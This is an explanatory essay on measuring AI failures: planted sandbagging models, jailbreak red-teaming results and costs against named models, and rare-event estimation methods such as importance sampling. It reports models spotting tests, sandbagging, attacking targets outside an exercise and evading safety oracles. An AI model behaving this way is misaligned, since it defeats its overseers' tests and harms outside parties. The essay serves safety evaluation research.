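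The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem while studying an incident in which a Claude model attacked a real software project during a test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but remarked more often that they were in a test. They may have become better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both. Recognizing tests doesn't fully explain the models' behavior, however, because the original model attacked no less when told that its target was a real and unrelated person.

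Few planted failures reproduce this problem. The password-locked sandbaggers come closest, because they hold back whenever the password is missing, as if they recognised every test. The models that Treutlein and colleagues say researchers should build next include saboteurs that notice an audit and behave well during it.

### Are planted failures like natural ones?

A detection rate from planted failures is useful only if natural failures are about as hard to find. There are reasons to think it could either overestimate or underestimate how often a red team would find natural failures.

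Planted failures may be too easy to find, because researchers usually add them with a short burst of training on one subject, which tends to leave a visible trace inside the model. Sheshadri and Ewart's team acknowledge that a behaviour which emerged gradually during ordinary training might be more diffuse and harder to spot. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether such late training makes hidden behaviours unrealistically easy to detect, and found that the results of looking inside a model depend strongly on how researchers trained it.

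These tests may also be too hard. A team that plants a failure can train away every clue it thinks of, as the sandbagging team did when it copied a weaker model's mistakes. Taylor and colleagues point out that their models never had to reason about holding back, because they were trained directly to do it. A model that learned to sandbag on its own might plan it in writing, where a monitor could catch it. But it might also adapt to the auditors' efforts, which a fixed habit can't do.

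Natural failures can take the same form as planted ones. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that learned something like a backdoor incidentally from their training data. Common repairs suppressed the bad behaviour in most settings, but certain cues still triggered it, so a test without those cues would have missed it.

Planted failures, however realistic, are also limited to those somebody has thought of. If nobody on either side would ever think of the electric heater, nobody will plant a failure that makes a robot misbehave near one, and the auditors' detection rate won't show whether they would have found such a failure.

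The usual reply to these objections is to plant many failures in many ways and compare the results, since nobody knows which version most resembles a future model's faults. Detection rates in AuditBench ranged from 22%, averaged over the tools on the hardest group of models, to 87% for the best tool on the easiest group. If a model had a 20% prior chance of a hidden failure and there were no false alarms, finding nothing would lower that chance to about 3% at the 87% detection rate, but only to 16% at the 22% rate.

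## What red teams and attackers find in deployed systems

Paid red teams, hobbyists and criminals all search the AI products that companies already sell, and they keep finding real failures, so nobody needs to plant any. But the total number of failures is unknown, and most of the searching concerns misuse, in which an attacker tries to get help that the model should refuse.

### Ten minutes, then seven hours

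The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works with the developers of leading models to test the models' safeguards. By December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. These jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

However, some models had become much harder to break. AISI compared two leading models released six months apart, measuring how long an expert red teamer took to find one attack that made the model answer a large share of forbidden requests about biology. Finding one for the first model took 10 minutes, because an already public attack worked on it. For the second, it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and the red teamer had to invent a new attack.

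Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the AISI red team's work, called expert time a "pretty rough metric". The 40-fold rise, from 10 minutes to seven hours, comes from a single pair of models. The first model might also have taken hours if other people had not already published an attack. But the red team had six more months of practice by the time it attacked the second model, so a team of constant skill might have needed more than seven hours.

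The time also depends heavily on the topic and the company:

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests against biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |

On a single model, changing the topic made almost as much difference as six months of progress. Companies have added monitors specifically for biological misuse, and AISI notes that topics with few innocent uses are easier to block without annoying ordinary users. A developer's report of seven hours for biology therefore shows very little about other topics. Models with public weights are even harder to protect, because users can cheaply train away the refusals and switch off any monitors, and the developer can't patch a copy on someone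 else's computer.

Making models more capable seems to do little by itself to make them resist attacks. AISI compared models' scores on difficult science questions with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). This seems to conflict with the formula of Panfilov and colleagues, in which a more capable target is much harder for a given attacker to break. Both can be true if companies' work on safeguards varies enough to largely hide the effect of capability. AISI attributes the differences in robustness mostly to effort and investment.

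In February 2026 AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. That May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team had recently taken about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. If that figure is comparable with the earlier ones, strong protection had spread beyond biology. Davies expects attacks to keep growing more complex, because the red team has developed more sophisticated methods whenever defenders have made progress.

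### The same attacks on four models

Hours of effort depend on who is searching, so a fair comparison between companies requires running the same search on each company's models. FAR.AI, which did much of the Go work, ran such a comparison in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) split common jailbreaks into 67 components, which can be combined into more than 100 million different attacks. On each model, they tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red teamer. The requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking.

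Attacks that did well on a few requests were then tested on larger sets. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one area.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
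| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The prices depend on how they are calculated. For hacking with Grok 4.5, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a cost of $24. The technical report also estimates what an attacker would spend to find and confirm a single reliable jailbreak, which comes to $206. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same method gives $307 to $581 in the four areas where the team found universal jailbreaks, so "under $300" holds for only one of the calculations. The models rank in the same order either way. All the prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools.

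Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to calculate the $14,000 as a lower limit on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by this kind of search. It is not the amount FAR.AI spent before declaring that a model had withstood the attacks. When a thousand random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the possible combinations work. Since there are 100 million combinations, each of the two stronger models could still have nearly 300,000 universal jailbreaks within the set of attacks that FAR.AI sampled from.

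The set also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies. Timm and colleagues say these can be particularly effective against the most robust models but take far more resources to run. Boundary Point Jailbreaking is such an attack, so AISI's success against the best-defended systems doesn't contradict FAR.AI's null result.

The automated judge probably made the counts too low. In a sample that people had also labelled, it missed 24% of successful attacks overall and 33% of those in biology. At the biology rate, an attack that worked on every biological request would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. This may partly explain why the team found no universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the judge's miss rate can't always have been that high, since it counted ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the earlier Grok 4.3.

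Judge error is a less likely explanation for the clean results of the two stronger models. People checked 100 responses from each of two earlier models by the same companies, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review they found no successful attacks.

Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In November 2026 the tracker put the chance that one attempt would break a newer model's safeguards on chemical weapons at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 attempts on Astra and 12 on Neon. Gray Swan and FAR.AI use different attacks, so these figures can't show whether OpenAI or Google has improved since July.

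### A bounty and a public demonstration

Anthropic trains filters called Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of these filters. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to all ten of its forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and nobody succeeded.

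That prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic built a version that used less computing power and refused less often, and in February 2025 it invited the public to attack it for a week. The demonstration had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. The company reported that 339 people together spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

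This result doesn't show that the bounty was badly run. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a success implied that the group would need more than 1,000 hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, and one find in 3,700 hours is consistent with this. If the true average had been 3,700 hours for both systems, the bounty would have had a 44% chance of finding nothing. Its result correctly suggested that universal jailbreaks were slow to find, but didn't show that none existed.

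The second crowd had nearly twice as many people as the first but put in less than a quarter more hours. Extra people may help more than extra hours, because someone who has run out of ideas gains little from more time. But Anthropic also changed the filters and the questions between the two tests, so nobody can tell from these results how much of the difference came from the second crowd. Anthropic could have found out by having the second crowd test the old prototype as well.

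Anthropic deployed the filters with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Davies's team has also attacked them and worked with the company to fix the weaknesses the team found. In the third version, outside experts again found universal jailbreaks after Anthropic's bounty programme had found no complete one. The latest version's better record also comes from the company's own programme.

Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards in their test to more than a year of work on several layers of defence. The repeated failures seem to have been useful, because each gave the developer something to fix.

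### Do the holes in software run out?

People have searched ordinary software for security holes for decades, so the records cover a longer period than those for AI systems. If a program had a fixed number of holes and people searched at a steady rate, reports of new holes should gradually become less frequent.

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Rescorla, 2005) used public vulnerability records to look for a decline in the rate at which security holes are discovered, and found no clear evidence of one. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) did find a decline. It followed 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security, over seven and a half years. Reports of holes that had been in the code since the start of the study became significantly rarer.

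Even there, progress was slow. Half of those original holes went unreported for at least 2.6 years, and later code introduced 38% of all the holes reported. Calendar time is also a poor measure of how much searching people have done. Reports can fall because people lose interest, or stay level because new people join the search while each hole gets harder to find.

An AI model is less likely than OpenBSD to improve steadily with age, because retraining can alter every weight in the model, while 61% of the code in the last version of OpenBSD studied had not changed since the study began. When Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the number of expert-chosen attacks that worked as universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to none, but the numbers in the other four areas were about the same or higher. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks in the new model than in the old one. A developer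 can't assume that the last version's record applies to a new one, even if the safeguards around it look the same.

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2017), Maillart, Zhao and colleagues studied 35 public bug bounty programmes. After each find, a researcher's chance of finding another bug in the same programme fell, and researchers tended to move on to newly launched programmes. Maillart and colleagues therefore advised managers to keep recruiting new people. A red team's falling rate of finds may likewise reflect the limits of its current members.

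AI models now search for failures too. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had passed a security design review and whose builders had not deliberately left any way in. Both models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, found a way in and solved the test. The builders' review had found nothing, like a red team that stops finding failures, but a different kind of searcher found what it had missed.

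Security engineers responded to the limits of attack testing by examining more than the finished product. A report quoted in Schneier on Security's *On AI Security* (2026) describes how, over 30 years, they added analysis of a program's code and design, and then standards for how a company develops its software. These give a developer evidence about parts of a system that no attacker has yet tried. But as Littlewood and Strigini warned, a development method builds up a good record slowly, and that record may not carry over to a product with new abilities.

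### From hours to a release decision

A developer who knows that an expert needs seven hours to break a model still has to decide whether that is enough protection. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work, or how much stronger they should get as models become more capable.

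In May 2025 AISI published *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which describes how a hypothetical developer could make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer first has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. It then puts the estimate into a mathematical model of how much that effort would discourage misuse. After release, it keeps updating the estimate so that it can respond quickly when the risk rises.

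Here is an example of the calculation with invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 people a year would try to use a model for a serious crime if it had no safeguards, and one in 1,000 would succeed because of its help, which makes ten crimes a year. The red team's experts need seven hours to get past the safeguards, and the developer guesses that a novice would need 70. If only 2% of the 10,000 would keep trying for 70 hours, 200 remain, and the expected number of crimes falls to 0.2 a year. A developer that had set its limit at 0.5 a year would release the model.

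The seven hours is the only figure in this calculation that comes from the red team. AISI expects novices to take far longer than experts, but the factor of ten is a guess, and so is the share of people who would persist. If 10% persisted instead of 2%, the model would lead to one crime a year and the developer would have to hold it back. Doubling the red team's hours would do little to improve either guess. The developer would learn more by watching novices attempt the same task and recording when they give up.

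A published jailbreak can also invalidate this calculation, because everyone else can then break the system in minutes. The risk returns to a rate of ten crimes a year until the developer blocks the method. To keep the yearly total under 0.5, public jailbreaks could circulate for only about 11 days a year. How quickly the developer notices and blocks them may therefore matter more than whether the first break took seven hours or 14.

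Jailbreaks that took equally long to find can also differ greatly in the harm they allow. One may work on a single topic and produce vague answers, while another works everywhere and is easy to copy. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. The scale covers how much capability an attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak applies and how easy it is to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The software industry already rates software vulnerabilities in a similar way.

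This kind of case suits harms that a society can tolerate at a low rate. If the crime in the example were a catastrophe, 0.2 a year would mean one every five years. To reduce that to one in 10,000 years by effort alone, the safeguards would have to deter all but one in 100,000 would-be attackers. A few hours of expert time can't support such a figure, so the argument would have to rely mainly on other obstacles, such as the difficulty of the laboratory work.

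### Finds that nobody reports

Attackers who find a jailbreak and intend to use it have good reason to keep it secret, and red teams also withhold a good deal. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that, before the trends report, AISI had shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. FAR.AI removed details of the successful attacks from its public report. Both have sound reasons for this, but the public record therefore gives only a minimum for the number of failures people have found.

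The record also omits many failed attempts. Someone who breaks a chatbot in an evening may post the result, while a hundred others who tried and failed post nothing. Davies observed that jailbreaking looks very easy on social media and can look very hard in company papers. Neither impression can be turned into a success rate without knowing how many people tried. Bounties and controlled tests are more informative because the organisers can count the participants and estimate the hours they spent.

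Deployed systems also change while people study them. When AISI finds an attack, it tells the company, which tries to block it. The time AISI measured then applies to a system that no longer exists. A company can also change a filter without renaming the model, so two tests run a month apart under the same model name may not be comparable.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns people who are trying to make a model misbehave, but the failures Christiano had in mind can also occur when nobody is trying to cause them. If we know how long a burglar needs to talk the kitchen robot into starting a fire, we still know little about how often it will leave newspapers on an electric heater without being tricked. Filters that look for suspicious requests may not prevent this accident, because the owner's request to clear the table is innocent.

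Such failures already occur in tests. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes scenarios in which the model's only instruction was to complete a cybersecurity exercise. The model attacked targets outside the exercise, more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. Every target was simulated, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally try to block such actions. The results therefore show what the model attempts without them, not how often the released product would cause harm.

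## Estimating failures too rare to find

Red teams and attackers can report only the failures they produce. In 2024 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposed estimating how likely a catastrophe is without having to find an input that causes one. A developer could then distinguish between two systems that passed every test when one fails once in a billion uses and the other far less often.

### How likely is the red team to succeed?

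A red team that builds test kitchens for the household robot picks a stove, an appliance and a request, partly by habit and partly by chance. ARC treats this whole procedure as a random process, D, that generates inputs. The developer then asks how likely D is to generate an input that leads to a catastrophe:

P = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

M(x) is what the system does with the input x, and C is the catastrophe oracle, which returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else. P is the probability that C returns 1 when x is drawn at random. After 10,000 inputs without a failure, a red team can't tell whether P is one in a million or one in 10^30. A developer with a good estimate of P could tell the difference, and could train the system to lower P without ever seeing it fail.

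A good estimator would also make the red team's job easier. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. To trigger the bad behavior, a red team would have to fake news articles from 2032, and one implausible detail could reveal that they were fake. With an estimator, the red team could fill in the president's name and other details at random. Some combination would probably look convincing, and the red team would not need to know which.

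To show how an estimate might work, ARC imagines an oracle that flags an action only if it is extreme in 20 particular ways at once. Researchers look inside the model and find a feature, a pattern of internal activity, that produces each of the 20. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the chance that all 20 are active together is

(1/100)^20 = 10^−40

No search could measure a probability this small. A computer that had run a billion tests every second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^27.

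The result depends on the features being independent. Suppose one input in a million contains a signal, such as a date, that switches on all 20 at once. Each feature could still be active on 1% of inputs, so the researchers would calculate 10^−40 as before. The true probability would be at least 10^−6, or 10^34 times higher.

ARC gives a small example of how an estimator can miss such a connection. The first layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input that gives yes half the time. The second layer computes the same function again and outputs 1 if the two answers match, which they always do. An estimator that models one layer at a time doesn't retain how the first layer computed its answer, so it treats the two answers as independent and puts the probability of a match at 0.5. ARC concluded that an estimator has to model all the layers together.

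Accurately estimating the probability of a rare failure is infeasible in general, because the problem is at least as hard as many that computer scientists believe no efficient program can solve. Rough estimates may still be possible. For example, if a logical formula has 100 conditions and each holds for 7/8 of all settings of its variables, multiplying gives (7/8)^100, or about 1.6 in a million, as an estimate of the share of settings that satisfy the whole formula. This estimate is right on average for random formulas, but it could be far too low for a formula chosen because many settings satisfy it. Training selects a network's weights in a similar way, so an estimator can't treat a trained network as a random one. ARC hopes to build the estimate alongside training, so that the estimate uses the same information that shaped the model.

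### Importance sampling

Statisticians already have a way to measure rare events with few tests, called importance sampling. It works as follows:

1. The tester chooses a new distribution of inputs, q, in which failures are much more common than in the original distribution, p.
2. The tester runs the system on inputs drawn from q.
3. Each failure counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, which corrects for how much more often q produces that input.
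4. The tester adds up these weights and divides by the number of tests.

Suppose one real kitchen in a million has a hot iron plate, and the robot puts newspapers on half of these plates. Random testing would take about two million kitchens to produce one fire. The developer instead builds test kitchens, half of which have a hot plate. In 1,000 tests, about 500 kitchens have one and about 250 catch fire. Hot plates are 500,000 times as common in the tests as in real kitchens, so each fire counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 250/500,000 divided by 1,000, or one in two million, which matches the true rate.

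Suppose that one real kitchen in 10,000 also has an electric heater switched on, and the robot always puts the newspapers on it. The developer hardly thought about heaters, so only one test kitchen in ten million has one. A fire on a heater would count as 1,000 failures, so the estimate is still right on average. But 1,000 tests have only a one in 10,000 chance of including a heater. Nearly every developer who tested this way would report a failure rate of one in two million when the true rate was about one in 10,000.

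The tester therefore needs a good idea of where the failures are. In 2018 Uesato and colleagues took the failures that earlier, weaker versions of each agent had made during training, and used them to train a predictor of f(x), the chance that the agent fails from the starting position x.

If the predictor is accurate, drawing each position in proportion to p(x) × √f(x) gives the most precise estimate of the failure rate. The square root keeps the tester from concentrating too heavily on the positions most likely to cause a fall. If two positions are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to cause a fall, the tester draws that one only ten times as often.

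Searching with such a predictor, they found a fall in 33 episodes instead of 110,000. Finding failures and estimating how often they occurred took minutes to hours instead of days.

### Activation extrapolation

If importance sampling finds no failures, its estimate is zero. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduces an alternative called activation extrapolation, which uses the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate how often it would produce an output that never appeared in the sample.

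Suppose the robot drops a pan only if its grip is weak and the pan is heavy. It drops nothing in 1,000 tests, because the weakest grips never coincided with the heaviest pans. The developer can still pair each of the 1,000 recorded grips with each of the 1,000 pans. If three of these million combinations would have ended in a drop, the estimated chance of a drop is three in a million. This works if grip and weight are independent. If the robot grips heavy pans harder, the estimate is too high, and if heavy pans tend to be greasy, it is too low.

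Wu and Hilton's main version does the same with a language model. Such a model works through text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Just before it chooses the next token, it has a list of internal numbers, from which it calculates a score for every token it could choose. To estimate how often a particular target token would win, the method goes through these steps:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the list of numbers each time.
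2. Find the direction in which the smallest push, on a suitable scale, would make the target token win.
3. Split each list into the part that lies along this direction and the part that does not, in such a way that the two parts are uncorrelated.
4. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives about 4.3 billion artificial lists.
5. Count the share of these in which the target token has the highest score.

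Sorting the lists saves the computer from checking all 4.3 billion one by one. Two uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other, for instance if both become extreme on the same unusual inputs. The method's estimate is then wrong in the same way as the estimate for greasy pans.

### A contest on small language models

To compare the methods, Wu and Hilton needed a rare event whose true probability they could measure. They fed eight kinds of random strings, such as English words or fragments of computer code, to three small language models with one, two and four layers. The "catastrophe" was the model choosing a particular target token. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of string to get the true probabilities, then picked up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,536 runs, so random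 testing would nearly always have missed the target token.

The researchers tried two kinds of importance sampling. The first measures how much each input token tends to raise the target's score, then draws the tokens that raise it more often. It treats each position in the string separately. The second takes a random walk, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the score, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination.

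For a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The penalty is 0 for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high, and 6.7 for one ten times too low. Penalizing underestimates more suits a test for catastrophes, where they are more dangerous. The table gives each method's average penalty. The constant guess represents random testing.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
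|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Activation extrapolation, recombined parts | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Activation extrapolation, bell curve fitted to the scores | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling performed best on every model. Both approaches beat random testing, though the bell curve did so only narrowly. When Wu and Hilton gave the recombination method many more runs, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling, evidently because it assumes independence.

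Critics reasonably count this first experiment as a negative result for ARC's approach, because the method its ideas inspired lost to the baseline. ARC had already reported in its 2024 proposal that it had not yet beaten importance sampling.

Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defends the approach with a case that importance sampling can't handle. The case is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces one chosen fingerprint, so importance sampling would return zero. But anyone who understands what the model does can treat its output as random and estimate the probability of that fingerprint at about 1 in 2^256.

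The two approaches also differ when used to train a model. Lowering the importance sampling estimate means finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them, which is adversarial training. Activation extrapolation could lower the probability of failures that no red team has found.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the outcome of the comparison between methods depends partly on how the estimates are scored. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no example and returned an estimate of zero, which would have received an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton had avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In practice, a developer would not have the true probabilities, because they are what the developer is trying to estimate.

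Parulekar and Liu instead scored the raw estimates, using a penalty that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and added their own method. The method starts with a population of internal states drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's normal activity. It keeps the states in which the target token comes closest to ranking first, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this until the target ranks first. If it keeps a tenth of the population in each of nine rounds, the estimate is (1/10)^9, or one in a billion.

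When overestimates and underestimates are penalized about equally, this method beat all the others on two of the three models and tied with Wu and Hilton's recombination method on the third. When underestimates are penalized much more, recombination did better, because its estimates tend to be too high. Methods that work on internal states can therefore beat importance sampling on this task. The task is still very different from estimating the risk of a catastrophe, since the event is a single token and the inputs are random strings.

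### Starting again with random networks

ARC has since moved to even simpler networks. Hilton describes a conjecture that guides this work, the matching sampling principle. It holds that a method that uses the network's structure, without sampling, should be able to estimate any quantity at least as well as random sampling can, because random sampling doesn't use that structure.

The first test was to estimate how often random inputs would switch on all the outputs of a one-layer network with random weights. ARC's method works through the outputs one by one and keeps a running approximation of the probabilities. Its estimates improved faster than sampling's as both methods were given more computation, and the researchers proved that it would keep up with sampling. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method for wide random networks that can also beat sampling, including on rare events.

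Random weights make the task much easier, because the network has no learned structure to discover. Hilton acknowledged that nobody had shown the principle to hold for realistic trained models. The conjecture also allows the method to receive advice, because someone may have to point out a backdoor in the network before the method can take it into account.

### From single tokens to whole answers

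Researchers have had more success with importance sampling in realistic conversations. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a model may occasionally comply with a request it usually refuses. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it responded to each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it responded to each 10,000 times.

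To estimate such rates with fewer answers, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activity so that it refused less. They sampled answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. If the two versions differ too much, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable, so they blended the versions to keep them close. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than random testing, and it could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

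The estimates changed greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000, a 300-million-fold increase. A sample of 10,000 answers is too small to check a figure of 5 in a trillion, but direct sampling confirmed that the most dangerous rewordings produced harmful answers sooner. An estimate for a single wording therefore gives little evidence of a model's safety in use.

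Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, mix a safe and an unsafe version of a model by combining their scores for each next token. A setting α of 0 gives the unsafe model and 1 gives the safe one. They measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at values of α where compliance is common, then extend the trend to α = 1 to estimate the rate for the safe model.

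Suppose a mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8. If compliance keeps falling tenfold at each step, the safe model will comply once in 100,000 times. Pernice and Aranguri found that the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose in the 4-billion-parameter model they studied. They took requests that the model had refused all 100 times and predicted which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their predictions were as good as those from random testing with up to 30 times as many answers, and better than those from importance sampling. This test measured how well the method sorted the requests into two groups, not whether its probabilities were accurate. The logarithm also might not fall in a straight line in other models.

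Physicists have long studied rare events, such as a material changing phase. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used one of their methods to study a small model trained on children's stories. The unwanted event was a story that is very hard to read. The program cuts a story short and has the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the new version at random, with a bias towards harder text. The researchers gradually increased the bias and corrected for it afterwards.

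With about the same amount of generated text, this method estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Longer runs might substantially change the estimates for the rarest stories, though those estimates were probably of the right order of magnitude. Many of the hardest stories were one syllable repeated dozens of times.

Reading difficulty rises gradually, so the program can detect when it is getting closer. A catastrophe may occur without any such gradual change beforehand. Dorman and colleagues note that such events would require a substitute measure that rises gradually as the event gets closer.

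### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer also needs to know how the risk grows when millions of people write their own requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that has never caused a failure can still have a measurable elicitation probability, so a test with no failures can show which queries were most likely to cause one.

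The most dangerous query in a large sample will usually be worse than the most dangerous one in a small sample, and Jones and colleagues found that the increase follows a pattern. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. For large n,

−ln Q(n) ≈ c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten highest values in the sample.

For example, suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10^−8, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has about 10^−4. Increasing the number of queries tenfold has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the probability will be 10^−2 (1%) for the most dangerous of 10,000 queries and 10^−1 (10%) for the most dangerous of 100,000, so a safeguard that held in every test could fail in use.

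To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a query would produce one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value.

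Across all the sample sizes tested for this task, 72% of forecasts were off by no more than one order of magnitude, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the most dangerous ones.

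Small probabilities also add up. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%, although no single query looks dangerous.

The forecasts can also help a red team choose its tools. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Choices based on the forecasts were right 63% of the time, and 79% of the time when the choice made more than a hundredfold difference.

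All these tests drew the small and large samples from the same source, and the large samples were at most about 1,000 times bigger. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model.

### Proofs about small changes

Certified robustness replaces sampling with proof, but only near inputs that the developer already has. A certificate proves that no input within a distance ε of a given input x changes the classifier's answer. One way to prove this is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values that each internal number could take, and check that the same answer scores highest throughout those ranges. For a photograph, ε might allow every pixel to become 1% brighter or darker, which covers far more variations than any search could try. But the certificate does not show that the answer is correct. A photograph of a kitchen with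 an electric heater differs by much more than 1% from any photograph without one, so if none of the developer's test kitchens has a heater, their certificates do not cover kitchens that do. An ε large enough to include those kitchens would also include so many other scenes that no useful classifier could give them all the same answer.

### What the estimates depend on

An estimate of P applies only to the process D that generates the inputs. If D produces a switched-on heater once in a trillion kitchens and the robot always fails there, the heater adds only one in a trillion to P. The developer would see a negligible risk, although one real kitchen in 10,000 has such a heater. ARC suggests widening D by adding noise to the training data. A wide enough D includes every possible input, but most of the catastrophic inputs might be unrealistic and obscure the few realistic ones. A deceptive system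 might also know about a future situation that the red team can't foresee. ARC hopes to address this by making the estimator use everything the system knows about the inputs it will meet, but nobody yet knows how to do that.

The oracle's mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. If it wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 100,000 and true failures occur once in a billion uses, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms for every true failure. Importance sampling makes this worse, because it steers towards whatever the oracle flags, including its mistakes. Missing catastrophes is less of a problem if the oracle catches at least some. An oracle that recognises 1% of catastrophes makes the estimate 100 times too low, but a deceptive system could still stand out from a harmless one. If the system can identify a kind of catastrophe that the oracle never recognises, it can cause that kind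 without raising the estimate.

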